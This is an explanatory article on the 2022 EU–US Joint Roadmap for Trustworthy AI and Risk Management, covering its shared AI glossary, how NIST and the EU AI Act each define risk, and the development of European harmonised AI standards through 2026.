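# The EU–US Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management

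## What the roadmap is and what it committed the two sides to

The EU–US Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI and Risk Management is a non-binding document of 1 December 2022 in which the European Union and the United States set out how they meant to cooperate on measuring and managing the risks of artificial intelligence. It covers a common vocabulary, international technical standards, tools for measuring the trustworthiness of AI systems, and the monitoring of AI risks. The full text, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), is eleven pages long, including a four-page appendix on each side's policies.

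Both sides were still drafting their main AI instruments at the time. The EU was negotiating the AI Act, a binding law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, was writing the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide. The roadmap was meant to let people working with one of these instruments understand, and where possible reuse, what people working with the other had done, without changing either instrument.

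Both governments already used the phrase "trustworthy AI", but they defined it slightly differently. The European Commission's expert group on AI used it to mean AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. NIST's draft had a longer list of qualities: valid and reliable, safe, fair, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, and protective of privacy. The American list does not include lawfulness. Under the EU definition, whether a system counts as trustworthy therefore depends partly on which law applies to it.

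### The Trade and Technology Council

The roadmap came out of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum of ministers and senior officials. Presidents Biden, von der Leyen and Michel founded the council at an EU–US summit in June 2021, according to the State Department text in *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington think tank. Three US cabinet members and two executive vice-presidents of the European Commission chaired it. Ten working groups continued its work between ministerial meetings, covering subjects from export controls to supply chains. Working Group 1, on technology standards, handled AI standards.

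The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council had no power to bind anyone, which can make negotiation quicker but limits what its decisions can achieve. After its first meeting, in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021, the council described its cooperation as "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side (U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council, 2021). It also did not write technical standards, as officials repeated when presenting the roadmap to outside groups, according to the European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023). In *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, Jeanmaire (2023) of Oxford University connected this loose design with the failure of the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, an earlier attempt at a full trade treaty.

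### From a stated intention to a text

Joint work on measurement goes back to that first meeting, when the two sides said in the Pittsburgh statement on AI that they would discuss tools for testing things such as accuracy and bias reduction. In the same annex, the United States "notes" the Commission's proposal for an AI law and the European Union "notes" the American framework, which in diplomatic language means that each acknowledges the other's work without endorsing it.

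The roadmap first appears as a plan in the *EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), from the council's second ministerial meeting, at Paris-Saclay on 16 May 2022. By then the council had an AI subgroup. The ministers promised a draft roadmap for their next meeting, with contributions from civil society, academia and business, and wrote that they were already "working to develop" a shared hub of measurement methods. By December the wording about the hub had changed to "intend", which is, if anything, a step back.

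Member states received a draft of the roadmap that autumn with the Council of the European Union's *Draft EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022). A new version followed on 29 November. In the covering note to the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022), the Commission asked for endorsement under the EU's procedure for "non-binding instruments", which shows that the European side classed the text as non-binding. The final version is dated 1 December. Four days later, at the third ministerial meeting, held outside Washington, the two sides announced in the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) that they had issued "a first Joint Roadmap".

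The roadmap does not promise that companies will be able to satisfy both sides' guidelines by following a single set of rules, as some officials had hoped. Shortly before the meeting, Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner and a co-chair of the council, told Science|Business, a research-policy news service, of a "transatlantic space for trustworthy AI" in which this would be possible.

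### The two instruments

NIST released a first draft of its framework in March 2022 and a second on 18 August, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). The second draft was current when the roadmap appeared. *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework* describes the framework's four core functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would govern by building a culture in which staff take risk seriously and someone answers for it. It would map by working out where employers will use the software and whom it could harm. It would measure by testing, say, how often the software rejects applicants from different groups, and manage by ranking the problems and deciding what to do about them.

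All of this is optional. The roadmap's appendix describes the framework as a way for organisations to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, not as a compliance mechanism or a stand-alone checklist. NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after the roadmap, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The agency is now revising it. A notice above the online text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) attributes the revision partly to a White House plan of July 2025, which told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

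The same recruitment firm would face quite different rules in Europe under the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. *Towards Strengthening the Transatlantic Tech Diplomacy* (Csernatoni, 2023) lists the proposal's four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Most of the duties apply to the high-risk level, which covers employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control and the courts. The firm would have to set up a risk management system, use good-quality data, document its work, inform its customers, provide for human oversight, and reach a high standard of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It would also have to pass an assessment before selling the product. Companies could assess some systems themselves, but others would need an outside certification body.

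The EU's AI Act was further from completion than the American guide. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, the day after the TTC meeting. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, twenty months after the roadmap.

The appendix shows that the two instruments share a common core. NIST's draft treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The proposed Act sorts systems by their purpose and by the severity and probability of the possible harm. Both governments used "risk-based approach" to mean fitting the effort, or the legal duty, to the likelihood and severity of harm. They differed over the range of systems to cover, since NIST wrote for AI of any kind, and over whether to make compliance compulsory.

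### What the document contains

The EU and US acknowledge near the beginning of the roadmap that they may have different views on the "allocation of responsibility for risk assessment", on "possible legal responsibility" for setting up a risk management system, and on the "appropriate balance between regulatory and voluntary measures". This left Brussels and Washington to answer most of a regulator's questions separately, including who must check recruitment software, what happens to a firm that does not check it, and whether checking is compulsory.

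What is left falls into three strands of activity:

- **Terminology.** The two sides would work towards compatible definitions of words such as risk, harm, bias, robustness and safety, drawing on existing work at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. A list of 65 terms followed in May 2023.
- **Standards and tools.** They would cooperate in international standards bodies, look for gaps in existing standards, and build a public online hub of metrics and methods. They also expected to support studies of the tools already in use.
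- **Monitoring of risks.** They would take steps towards a regularly updated tracker of existing and emerging risks, and towards tests whose results both sides could use. Here the text has a sensible warning about accuracy scores, which do not show whether a system is fit for use until someone considers where it will operate and what harm an error would do there.

The implementation plan then divides the work into short-term and long-term objectives.

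| Area | Short-term objectives | Long-term objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Set up three expert groups, with work plans and plans for consulting outsiders | Hold expert workshops; review progress and update the roadmap if needed; share results |
| Terminology | Map the terms in key EU and US documents and in international standards | Develop or revise a shared understanding of the terms |
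| Standards | Survey international standards and each side's part in writing them; choose some for cooperation; encourage experts to take part | Organise possible cooperation in standards bodies; support experts in developing or applying standards |
| Tools | Agree on a process for selecting and revising tools, and on criteria for judging them | Identify metrics and methods for the shared hub; update and maintain it |
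| Risks | Settle the aims and method of tracking existing risks; choose a research method for testing emerging ones | Create benchmarks and evaluations; forecast future risks |

Nearly everything in the short-term column is preparation. Outputs that an outsider could use, such as benchmarks or a stocked hub, are in the long-term column. The plan provides for a method of tracking risks, but the two sides do not commit in either column to building the tracker.

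The roadmap's wording is noncommittal. The governments "intend" to build the hub and "expect" to support studies, which "could" inform standards. The word "will" mostly describes how the work would proceed rather than results either side must deliver. The roadmap sets no budget or deadline, does not define "short-term", and names no agency to lead any of the expert groups. If one side did nothing, the other could only raise it at the next meeting.

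### Why start with words and measurements

Governments that disagree about what the law should require can still agree on how to measure something. The recruitment firm would have to test for bias in Europe and might choose to do so in America. If both sides accept the same definition of bias and the same way of measuring it, the firm can use one test for both. Otherwise it has to pay for two tests, and neither regulator can learn much from the other's results. Either way, each government decides how much bias to allow.

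Vocabulary comes before measurement because two laboratories cannot compare scores for "robustness" until they mean the same thing by it. The hub was to build on the terminology work in this way.

The shared vocabulary could also influence rules. Harmonised standards were to supply the detailed content of the AI Act. These are European technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. European standards bodies can adopt suitable international standards for this purpose, and NIST was considering how to bring its definitions closer to ISO's. An international standard that both sides had helped to write could therefore change practice in Europe and America without a vote in Congress or the European Parliament.

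There were also trade and geopolitical reasons for a common approach. The two sides said they would follow World Trade Organization principles under which countries base technical rules on international standards, so that the rules do not become needless barriers to imports. In Reuters' *U.S., EU plan AI road map at upcoming trade, technology council meeting*, the US commerce official Marisa Lago also cited authoritarian governments' very different approach to security and risk, and the need to protect smaller firms from being locked out of new digital markets.

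### First reactions

Critics complained both that the roadmap did too little and that it did too much. Science|Business' *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road* (2022), published the day after the ministerial, quoted the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) as saying that the roadmap "does not by itself advance democratic values or protect universal human rights". Before the meeting, the CAIDP had sent the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) four demands, including a suspension of facial surveillance and the implementation of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House document. The criticism is accurate as a description of the text, since the roadmap bans nothing. It also applies to the ministers' joint statement, which promised that the cooperation would "protect the universal human rights and dignity of our citizens". It is weaker as a demand on the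 TTC, which had no legal powers and could have called for a suspension of facial surveillance but could not have imposed one.

Jeanmaire saw the same limit but was more forgiving. Jeanmaire argued that the "non-binding nature" of the council as a whole restricts its impact, but considered the roadmap itself a significant step forward. Europeans were angry about American subsidies for electric cars, and the EU commissioner Thierry Breton stayed away from the December meeting because its agenda gave such disputes too little time. Jeanmaire thought the relative absence of these disputes helped make progress on AI possible.

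The argument can't be tested, but the dispute over the AI Act makes it plausible. Csernatoni reports that Washington was then warning the EU that risk-management duties for the makers of general-purpose AI, many of them large American companies, could be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. Talks on legal duties would have run into the same disagreement. Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps* that the two sides were only trying to make separate policies work together through a shared understanding of key terms, not to harmonise regulation, and that this gave the council a practical way to turn its general ideas into action. Omaar added that the officials still had to prove they could carry it out.

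Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, welcomed the roadmap but told Science|Business that its objectives on standards "lack concreteness". The roadmap's modest subject and non-binding status do not excuse this. In the same joint statement of 5 December, the ministers aimed for a common standard for charging heavy electric vehicles by 2024 at the latest, and they could have set a target year for the AI objectives too.

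Consumer groups had the opposite worry, that the roadmap "goes too far" in defining key concepts. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, and its transatlantic partner network made this objection in *EU-US roadmap on AI risks interfering with EU’s artificial intelligence regulation* (2023), arguing that elected legislators should define those concepts. In their longer paper, *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023), they warned, for example, that if the TTC defined bias too narrowly, the definition might leave out kinds of discrimination that EU law covers. They also wrote that most consumer groups had no part in the consultation on the draft, which is hard to reconcile with the promise made at Paris-Saclay.

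A non-binding glossary cannot override a statute, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of EU law. The indirect danger was that standards bodies might adopt a transatlantic definition while lawmakers were still debating their own. The officials who drew up the first list of terms evidently saw this danger, because they did not define some words that lawmakers or other institutions had yet to settle.

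## The shared list of AI terms

The roadmap's first publication was a glossary. The EU and US issued it on 31 May 2023 after their fourth ministerial meeting, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement*. It gives joint definitions of 65 terms. An annex lists another 41 pending terms, which the experts left undefined because lawmakers or other institutions were still working on them.

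### How the experts built the list

The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* briefly describes how the expert group on terminology, one of three that the roadmap had called for, chose and defined its terms. The group first asked whether each candidate term was essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI and whether defining it would advance cooperation between the EU and the US. The experts then searched policy documents, international standards and academic papers for existing definitions. A typical entry gives an EU definition and a US one, each with its source, followed by a joint definition that adopts one of them, merges the two or replaces both.

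The experts grouped the terms into five clusters:

| Cluster | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI lifecycle | 21 | machine learning, data poisoning, synthetic data |
| Measurement | 6 | accuracy, test, validation |
| Technical system attributes | 15 | algorithm, neural network, human-centric AI |
| Governance | 2 | auditability, standard |
| Trustworthy | 21 | safety, reliability, discrimination |

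Governance has only two entries because most of its vocabulary, such as "provider", "importer" and "documentation", is on the pending list. Some of the included terms are hard to reconcile with the selection questions. For example, "chatbot" is in the trustworthy cluster with a definition from the Oxford English Dictionary, but it is not obvious why the term is needed to understand a risk-based approach.

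The columns also don't always match their headings. The experts meant to define terms that both sides had already defined, yet the EU column is blank in about 20 entries. Five of the six measurement terms come from the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, and have no EU definition. In those cases the "joint" definition is an American one that the Europeans accepted. Under "profiling", by contrast, the US column quotes the EU's data protection regulation.

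The first edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* credits the work only to "Working Group 1 experts", although consumer groups had asked the EU and US to say who would be in the expert groups. The second edition names six people. Jesse Dunietz, Reva Schwartz and Elham Tabassi worked at NIST, and Irina Orssich at the European Commission's digital department. The other two were Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and Gry Hasselbalch of InTouchAI.EU, an EU-funded project. The group had gained new expertise since the first edition, so these six may not be exactly the people who wrote the first edition.

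### From two columns to one definition

The experts defined "trustworthy AI" by joining the two sides' texts, so neither side had to give anything up. The entry opens with the EU wording that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. NIST's list of qualities follows, and then a closing EU sentence extends the idea to every process and actor in a system's life cycle. The experts did not say how the EU and NIST texts relate. Recruitment software with every quality on NIST's list would still fail the joint definition if it broke a European rule on personal data.

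For "safety", the experts had to choose between two definitions, and they took the one in the US column unchanged. That definition, from an ISO technical specification, is that AI systems should not, "under defined conditions", endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The definition in the EU column comes from research by Amodei and colleagues on accidents in machine learning. It describes unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make some other implementation error.

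The ISO wording widened the term to cover AI of any kind and harm from any cause, but the change also removed the only explanation of how a learning system goes wrong. The ISO text does not mention people's rights. Recruitment software that turns away qualified women can therefore be "safe", because it endangers nobody's life, health or property in the ordinary sense. A reader has to look under "bias" or "discrimination" to find the problem.

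The experts preferred the EU definition of "reliability" to the one in the US column. The US column has an OECD definition from statistics, the closeness of a first estimate to later estimates of the same thing, which suits a growth figure that an agency later revises. The EU text calls a system reliable if it "behaves as expected", even on inputs it was not trained or tested on. That is closer to what people want from an AI system, but it is harder to measure than the gap between two estimates, because someone must first decide what counts as expected and a laboratory cannot test inputs that nobody has thought of.

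The entry also overlaps with "robustness". The technical part of that term's definition is the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances. Two laboratories could therefore run the same test and report the result under different names, one as reliability and the other as robustness. The roadmap started with vocabulary to prevent this kind of inconsistency.

### The missing words

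In the roadmap, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council gave nine examples of key terms that needed compatible definitions. The experts defined five of them: "trustworthy", "bias", "robustness", "safety" and "security". They put "risk" and "harm" on the pending list. "Risk threshold" and "interpretability" appear on neither list, and the experts gave no reason for leaving them out. The roadmap's short-term objectives also mention risk management, risk tolerances and risk perception, but none has an entry.

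The list's joint text on trustworthy AI requires systems to be fair, transparent, explainable and interpretable, but the list has no entry for any of these qualities. The closest entry is "opacity", with a note that it is usually an antonym for transparency.

The pending list in effect answered the consumer groups, who wanted legislators to define such concepts. In their February 2023 paper, they had pointed out that product safety and chemicals legislation already defined terms such as "safety" and "risk", and that national law in the member states defined "harm". Other terms, such as "AI system", were being negotiated as part of the AI Act. A transatlantic definition that arrived before the Act took effect could pre-empt the legislators. The experts may not have had the paper in mind, but they accepted its main point. They left out terms that were going through a legislative process "in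 order not to interfere", and said they did not aim to harmonise the two legal systems completely.

They did not apply the rule consistently. They defined "safety", which the consumer groups gave as an example of a word that EU law had already settled, and "bias", which the groups expected standards bodies to define after the Act's adoption. They took part of the definition of "input data" from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which was still under negotiation, but postponed defining "training data" and "testing data". They listed "validation" as both defined and pending.

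The rule did little harm by leaving words such as "importer" and "distributor" undefined. These are legal roles with duties under the AI Act, and a voluntary American framework does not need them. A joint definition in May 2023 could have been out of date within months.

The lack of other definitions was a serious problem. The experts' list of AI terms does not define artificial intelligence, and it includes an entry on "harmful bias" without defining harm. The European Commission later invited comments on the list and described its 65 terms as "essential to understanding risk-based approaches to AI", although risk was not one of them. The two expert groups that were to track risks and choose ways of measuring them needed definitions of "risk", "harm" and "incident" from the start, but all three were still pending.

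### Two definitions of risk

NIST had already settled the meaning of "risk" by then. As in the draft, it still combined how likely an event is with how large its consequences would be. Those consequences can be positive, negative or both, according to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF. In a draft of the framework, NIST had noted that some interpretations of risk cover only bad outcomes and that it intended to use a broader one.

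The AI Act defines risk more narrowly, combining how likely harm is with how severe it would be, according to the final text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The European Parliament's negotiating text, as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, has the same wording, so legislators were working on the definition and the experts had grounds for calling it pending.

The two definitions are close enough that a joint one looks achievable. When NIST turns to negative events, it describes risk as a function of the size of the harm and its likelihood, which is almost the European text. The experts could have agreed on that half and noted that the American framework also counts opportunities. They would still have had several things to settle:

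- **Benefits.** Suppose the recruitment software finds good candidates whom human recruiters overlook, but sometimes rejects people unfairly. Under NIST's definition both effects are consequences and can go into the same risk assessment. Under the Act only the unfair rejections count as risk.
- **Harm to whom.** NIST lists individuals, groups, communities, organisations, society, the environment and the planet. A firm's own losses can therefore count. The Act's list of definitions has no entry for "harm" at all, so in this case waiting for the legislators did not produce a definition to borrow.
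- **Combining the two parts.** Neither side gives a formula. Take a fault with a 10% chance of harm of severity 1, and another with a 0.1% chance of harm of severity 50. Multiplication gives 0.1 and 0.05, so the common, minor fault is the bigger risk. A regulator who gives extra weight to severe harm would reverse the order.
- **Rights.** Probability and severity suggest numbers, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgement. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project with Carnegie Mellon University, takes this tension in the Act as its starting point.

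A shared definition of risk tolerance would have been harder to agree on, because it would have raised the disagreement over voluntary and binding rules that the roadmap had set aside. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, and lets the organisation set the level within the limits of the law. European legislators did not intend to let firms set that level for high-risk systems.

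### The second edition

The Commission and NIST collected comments on the list from 27 October to 24 November 2023 and received 34 contributions. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council reported in the second edition, prepared for its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024, that the experts first removed off-topic comments and comments on pending terms, so nobody could use the consultation to propose a definition of risk, or even to show that people wanted one.

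Contributors did not comment on 24 of the 65 terms, and the experts read this as "evidence of an emerging consensus". This is weak evidence, because people may skip a term they agree with, but they may also skip one because it does not interest them, they know little about it or four weeks is a short time. If each of the 34 contributors had commented on two terms picked at random, the expected number of terms without comments would be 65 × (63/65)³⁴, or about 22. Real contributors do not choose at random, but the calculation shows that 24 terms could go without comment even if there were no consensus. The experts could have tested for agreement by asking people to accept or reject each definition.

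The experts considered changes to 27 of the 41 terms that drew comments, and amended 24. They set the other 14 aside because the proposals did not meet their criteria. They also added 13 terms. Nine came from the consultation, including "prompt", "data leakage" and "confabulation". The other four, "AI system", "training data", "deep fake" and "life cycle of an AI system", had been on the pending list. The second edition prints only the new and amended entries, so readers need both editions. It lists "deep learning" as amended but gives no new text for it.

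Many of the changes are improvements. The first edition defined a model as a function that takes features and predicts labels, which describes a spam filter better than a chatbot. The new entry covers predicting the next word of a sequence and choosing a robot's next action. The first edition also divided large language models into "generative or discriminatory" types. The second term should have been "discriminative", the technical word for models that sort things into classes. The experts removed this mistake, an unfortunate one in a document with a separate entry on discrimination. The list gives "confabulation" as another name for hallucination, meaning false output from generative AI that can look plausible to the user.

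The definition of "bias" changed the most between the first and second editions. The first edition's entry on AI bias began by describing "harmful AI bias" as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes. Another entry, for "harmful bias", was mostly about people's conscious and unconscious prejudice, and readers could reasonably wonder how the two differed. The second edition defines bias as an AI system's "differential treatment of different groups", which need not be an error or unfair, and harmful bias as bias with negative impacts, such as unfair or discriminatory outcomes.

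Under the new wording, the recruitment firm can first look for bias by comparing how the software treats different groups, and then someone has to judge whether any difference does harm. The wording also partly addresses the consumer groups' fear of a definition too narrow to cover all the discrimination that EU law prohibits, because a claimant would not have to show an error first. However, it no longer covers a systematic mistake that affects every group equally, which a statistician would call bias. The revised entry on discrimination introduces its examples with "such as", which keeps the list open, but it names only ethnicity, culture and religion, while the EU column in 2023 also named sex, disability, age and sexual orientation.

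This is how the roadmap's nine terms stood after both editions:

| Term in the roadmap | May 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | Defined | Amended, with a sentence on human rights and democratic values |
| Bias | Defined | Amended |
| Robustness | Defined | Unchanged |
| Safety | Defined | Unchanged |
| Security | Defined | Unchanged |
| Risk | Pending | Still undefined |
| Harm | Pending | Still undefined |
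| Risk threshold | Not listed | Still undefined |
| Interpretability | Not listed | Still undefined |

The experts had a good reason to leave out "risk" in 2023, but it is hard to see one in 2024. They cited the 2024 text of the AI Act as the source for "deep fake" and drew on it for "training data", so they were willing to use the law once its wording was stable. NIST's definition of "risk" was already more than a year old. The experts wrote that they had reviewed the pending terms to decide which to add, but did not explain why they still left out "risk".

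### Who has used the list

No law or technical standard is known to have taken a definition from the list. The AI Act and the list share language, but the documented borrowing was from the Act.

Later American glossaries use definitions from sources other than the joint list. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, took its definition of artificial intelligence from a US statute and its definition of "interpretability" from NIST's framework. It adapted its definition of "federated learning", which both editions of the joint list define, from a journal article and an engineering standard. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology uses the EU AI Act's definition of artificial intelligence. The roadmap was meant to encourage this kind of transatlantic borrowing, but here it happened without the joint list.

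*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions from academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It quotes the entry on "model" from the list's second edition as an example of a definition that treats the model as the core component of a system. The entry is somewhat useful because the AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties and defines "general-purpose AI model" without first defining "AI model".

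The same study helps explain why the list has had so little influence. Sun and colleagues trace most regulatory and standards definitions back to the OECD. The transatlantic experts also took their definition of "AI system" from the OECD, and their entry for "life cycle of an AI system" from an OECD text that was still forthcoming. The Act's definition of an AI system is nearly identical to the OECD's. Anyone who wanted a definition that both sides could accept could already get one from the OECD, which has many more members.

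## Standards, measurement tools and the tracking of risks

Besides the terminology group, the roadmap called for an expert group on standards and tools and another on monitoring AI risks. Ministers announced the launch of all three in a joint statement at Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023 (White House, 2023). The terminology group had its 65 terms ready the same day. The other two groups are not known to have published anything.

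### The survey of standards

The standards group was to start with a landscape analysis, which would survey international standards and each side's part in writing them. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council named AI trustworthiness, bias and risk management as the first subjects. Since the council did not write standards itself, the analysis could at most show both governments where to send their experts. That is still useful, because the people who attend standards committees draft the standards.

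At Luleå, ministers reported that the experts had "mapped the respective involvement" of the EU and the US in standardisation to find AI standards of mutual interest. This mapping is roughly half of the planned analysis. The ministers named none of the standards, and no public copy of the map is known.

The next two ministerial meetings added little. The White House's *Readout of U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Fifth Ministerial Meeting* (2024) has one sentence on the roadmap, in which the American co-chairs "noted progress" without giving an example. Digital Policy Alert records the same January meeting as the publication of a report on the roadmap, but its summary describes only the meeting. The Commission's press release, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, does not mention the roadmap.

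In April 2024 the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council listed standards for heavy-vehicle chargers, plastics recycling and 3D printing as the "tangible outcomes" of two years of cooperation on standards. None of them concerned AI. Charging plugs are easier to standardize because engineers on both sides can check whether they fit, while AI standards also require deciding how much discrimination is acceptable.

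### How an international standard gets legal weight

The roadmap's authors cared about international standards because one document can do two jobs. In Europe it can become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, in five steps:

1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies. For AI it chose two of them, CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 does the drafting.
2. JTC 21 looks for an international text that meets the request. It can adopt one as it stands, adopt one with European changes, or write its own.
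3. National standards bodies hold a public enquiry on the draft, send comments and vote. In the enquiry on a quality management standard they had 12 weeks, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), could also comment.
4. The national bodies normally vote again on the final text. If they approve it, each of them must make it a national standard without alteration.
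5. The Commission assesses the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the presumption of compliance applies to the duties that the standard covers.

Without the last step, an ISO standard creates no such presumption, however many companies use it.

The American route is much shorter. The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, so a company can pick a standard and use it to carry out part of the framework. NIST wants standards bodies to build the framework into international standards, and has made it a priority to keep aligning the framework with those standards. An idea from NIST could therefore enter an ISO standard and reach European law through JTC 21, and the same standard could also help American companies unfamiliar with the AI Act.

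### Risk management as a test case

Risk management was one of the roadmap's three starting subjects, and both sides already had a text on it. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, and NIST's framework deals almost entirely with risk management. There are also two international standards. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and outside auditors can certify companies against it.

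| | Article 9 | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding for high-risk systems | Voluntary | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary, with optional certification |
| Starting point | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Effects on people, organisations and the environment, good or bad | The organisation's objectives | The organisation's objectives, plus an assessment of effects on people and society |
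| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The provider, within the Act's requirements | The organisation, within the law | The organisation | The organisation |

The process is broadly the same in all four. The recruitment firm has to work out what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad it would be, decide what to do, and keep monitoring the software once it is in use. It could test once how the software ranks applicants of different ages and use the results under NIST's "measure" function, in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, and in its Article 9 file. A single standard could therefore cover this part of the work in both the EU and the US.

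A firm may have a financial reason not to fix a fault that its test finds. Suppose the test shows that the software ranks qualified applicants over 55 too low. Retraining it would cost €400,000, and the firm expects the fault to cost it €100,000 in complaints and lost customers. ISO/IEC 23894 builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". If the firm's objective is profit, the sensible response under that definition is to record the fault and leave it unfixed.

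Under ISO/IEC 23894, organisations should consider effects on individuals and societies, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires them to assess those effects. But the organisation decides how much weight to give them. NIST's framework also includes harm to applicants, but it lets the firm rank its risks partly by its available resources and accept some risks.

Article 9 gives the firm less discretion. The firm must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, then control what it cannot eliminate. It must also give the employers who use the software the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. The remaining risk must be acceptable. Retraining costs more than the complaints, but that alone does not make the risk acceptable, because the older applicants bear the harm rather than the firm.

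JTC 21 dealt with this difference by writing a European standard. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Its annex on ISO 31000 is for information only. The only document it treats as binding on its users is another European draft.

The method comes from product safety. A provider traces each risk along a chain from hazard to harm. For the recruitment firm, the hazard might be training data from years in which employers hired few older people. An employer creates the hazardous situation by relying on the resulting ranking, and the harm is that a qualified applicant is rejected because of age. The firm would then have to choose control measures in a set order of preference, check that they work, judge the remaining risk, and collect information after releasing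 the product.

The draft requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk rather than fixing the levels itself, and its annexes give guidance on doing so for interferences with fundamental rights. The firm still has to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many, and must be ready to defend its answer to a regulator. In practice, this is closer to NIST's idea of risk tolerance than the Act's wording suggests.

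An American company could use the European draft voluntarily, but it would also find gaps. The draft includes damage to property and the environment only when the damage can affect people's health, safety or rights. NIST counts harm to the planet in its own right, as well as harm to the organisation. The company would have to deal with these harms separately.

NIST has published crosswalks, which are tables matching the parts of its framework to those of another text. One, from January 2023, covers ISO/IEC 23894, and another covers ISO/IEC 42001. NIST also compared the framework's qualities of trustworthy AI with the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, since there was no final text yet. No official crosswalk to the final Article 9 is known. These tables save a compliance officer some searching, but they cannot create a presumption of compliance, and matching headings can hide the fact that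 one text protects applicants while the other protects the firm.

### The European standards in 2026

The first harmonised standard under the Act arrived almost four years after the roadmap. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286 in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. EN 18286 is the quality management standard whose enquiry Smith described, and it supports Article 17 of the Act. JTC 21 wrote it even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. Smith explains that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act, which is a product safety law. That aim differs from running an organisation well, and Article 9 differs from the ISO texts on risk in the same way.

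The risk management standard is further behind. JTC 21 submitted the draft for enquiry in May 2026. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments from 10 May to 9 July. The German enquiry ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A draft on record-keeping, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also went out for enquiry in May. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), so there is still time for these standards to be useful.

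So far, JTC 21 has met the Act's central management duties with its own texts. It chose to write its own text even on risk management, the roadmap's intended starting point, and the first text to get through was not from ISO. The international route is still open, however. In autumn 2025, Smith reported that experts had reached consensus on another draft, ISO/IEC 24970, which was heading to a joint ISO and European ballot.

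### Who may write Europe's standards

American critics doubted from the start that Europe wanted American help with standards. Omaar, of the Center for Data Innovation, called standards the "key litmus test" of the roadmap and cited a 2022 report by ITIF, an affiliated think tank. The report argued that Europe's actions contradicted its promises to work with the United States on standards, because Europe had shut out experts from foreign firms that had contributed usefully to European standards for years.

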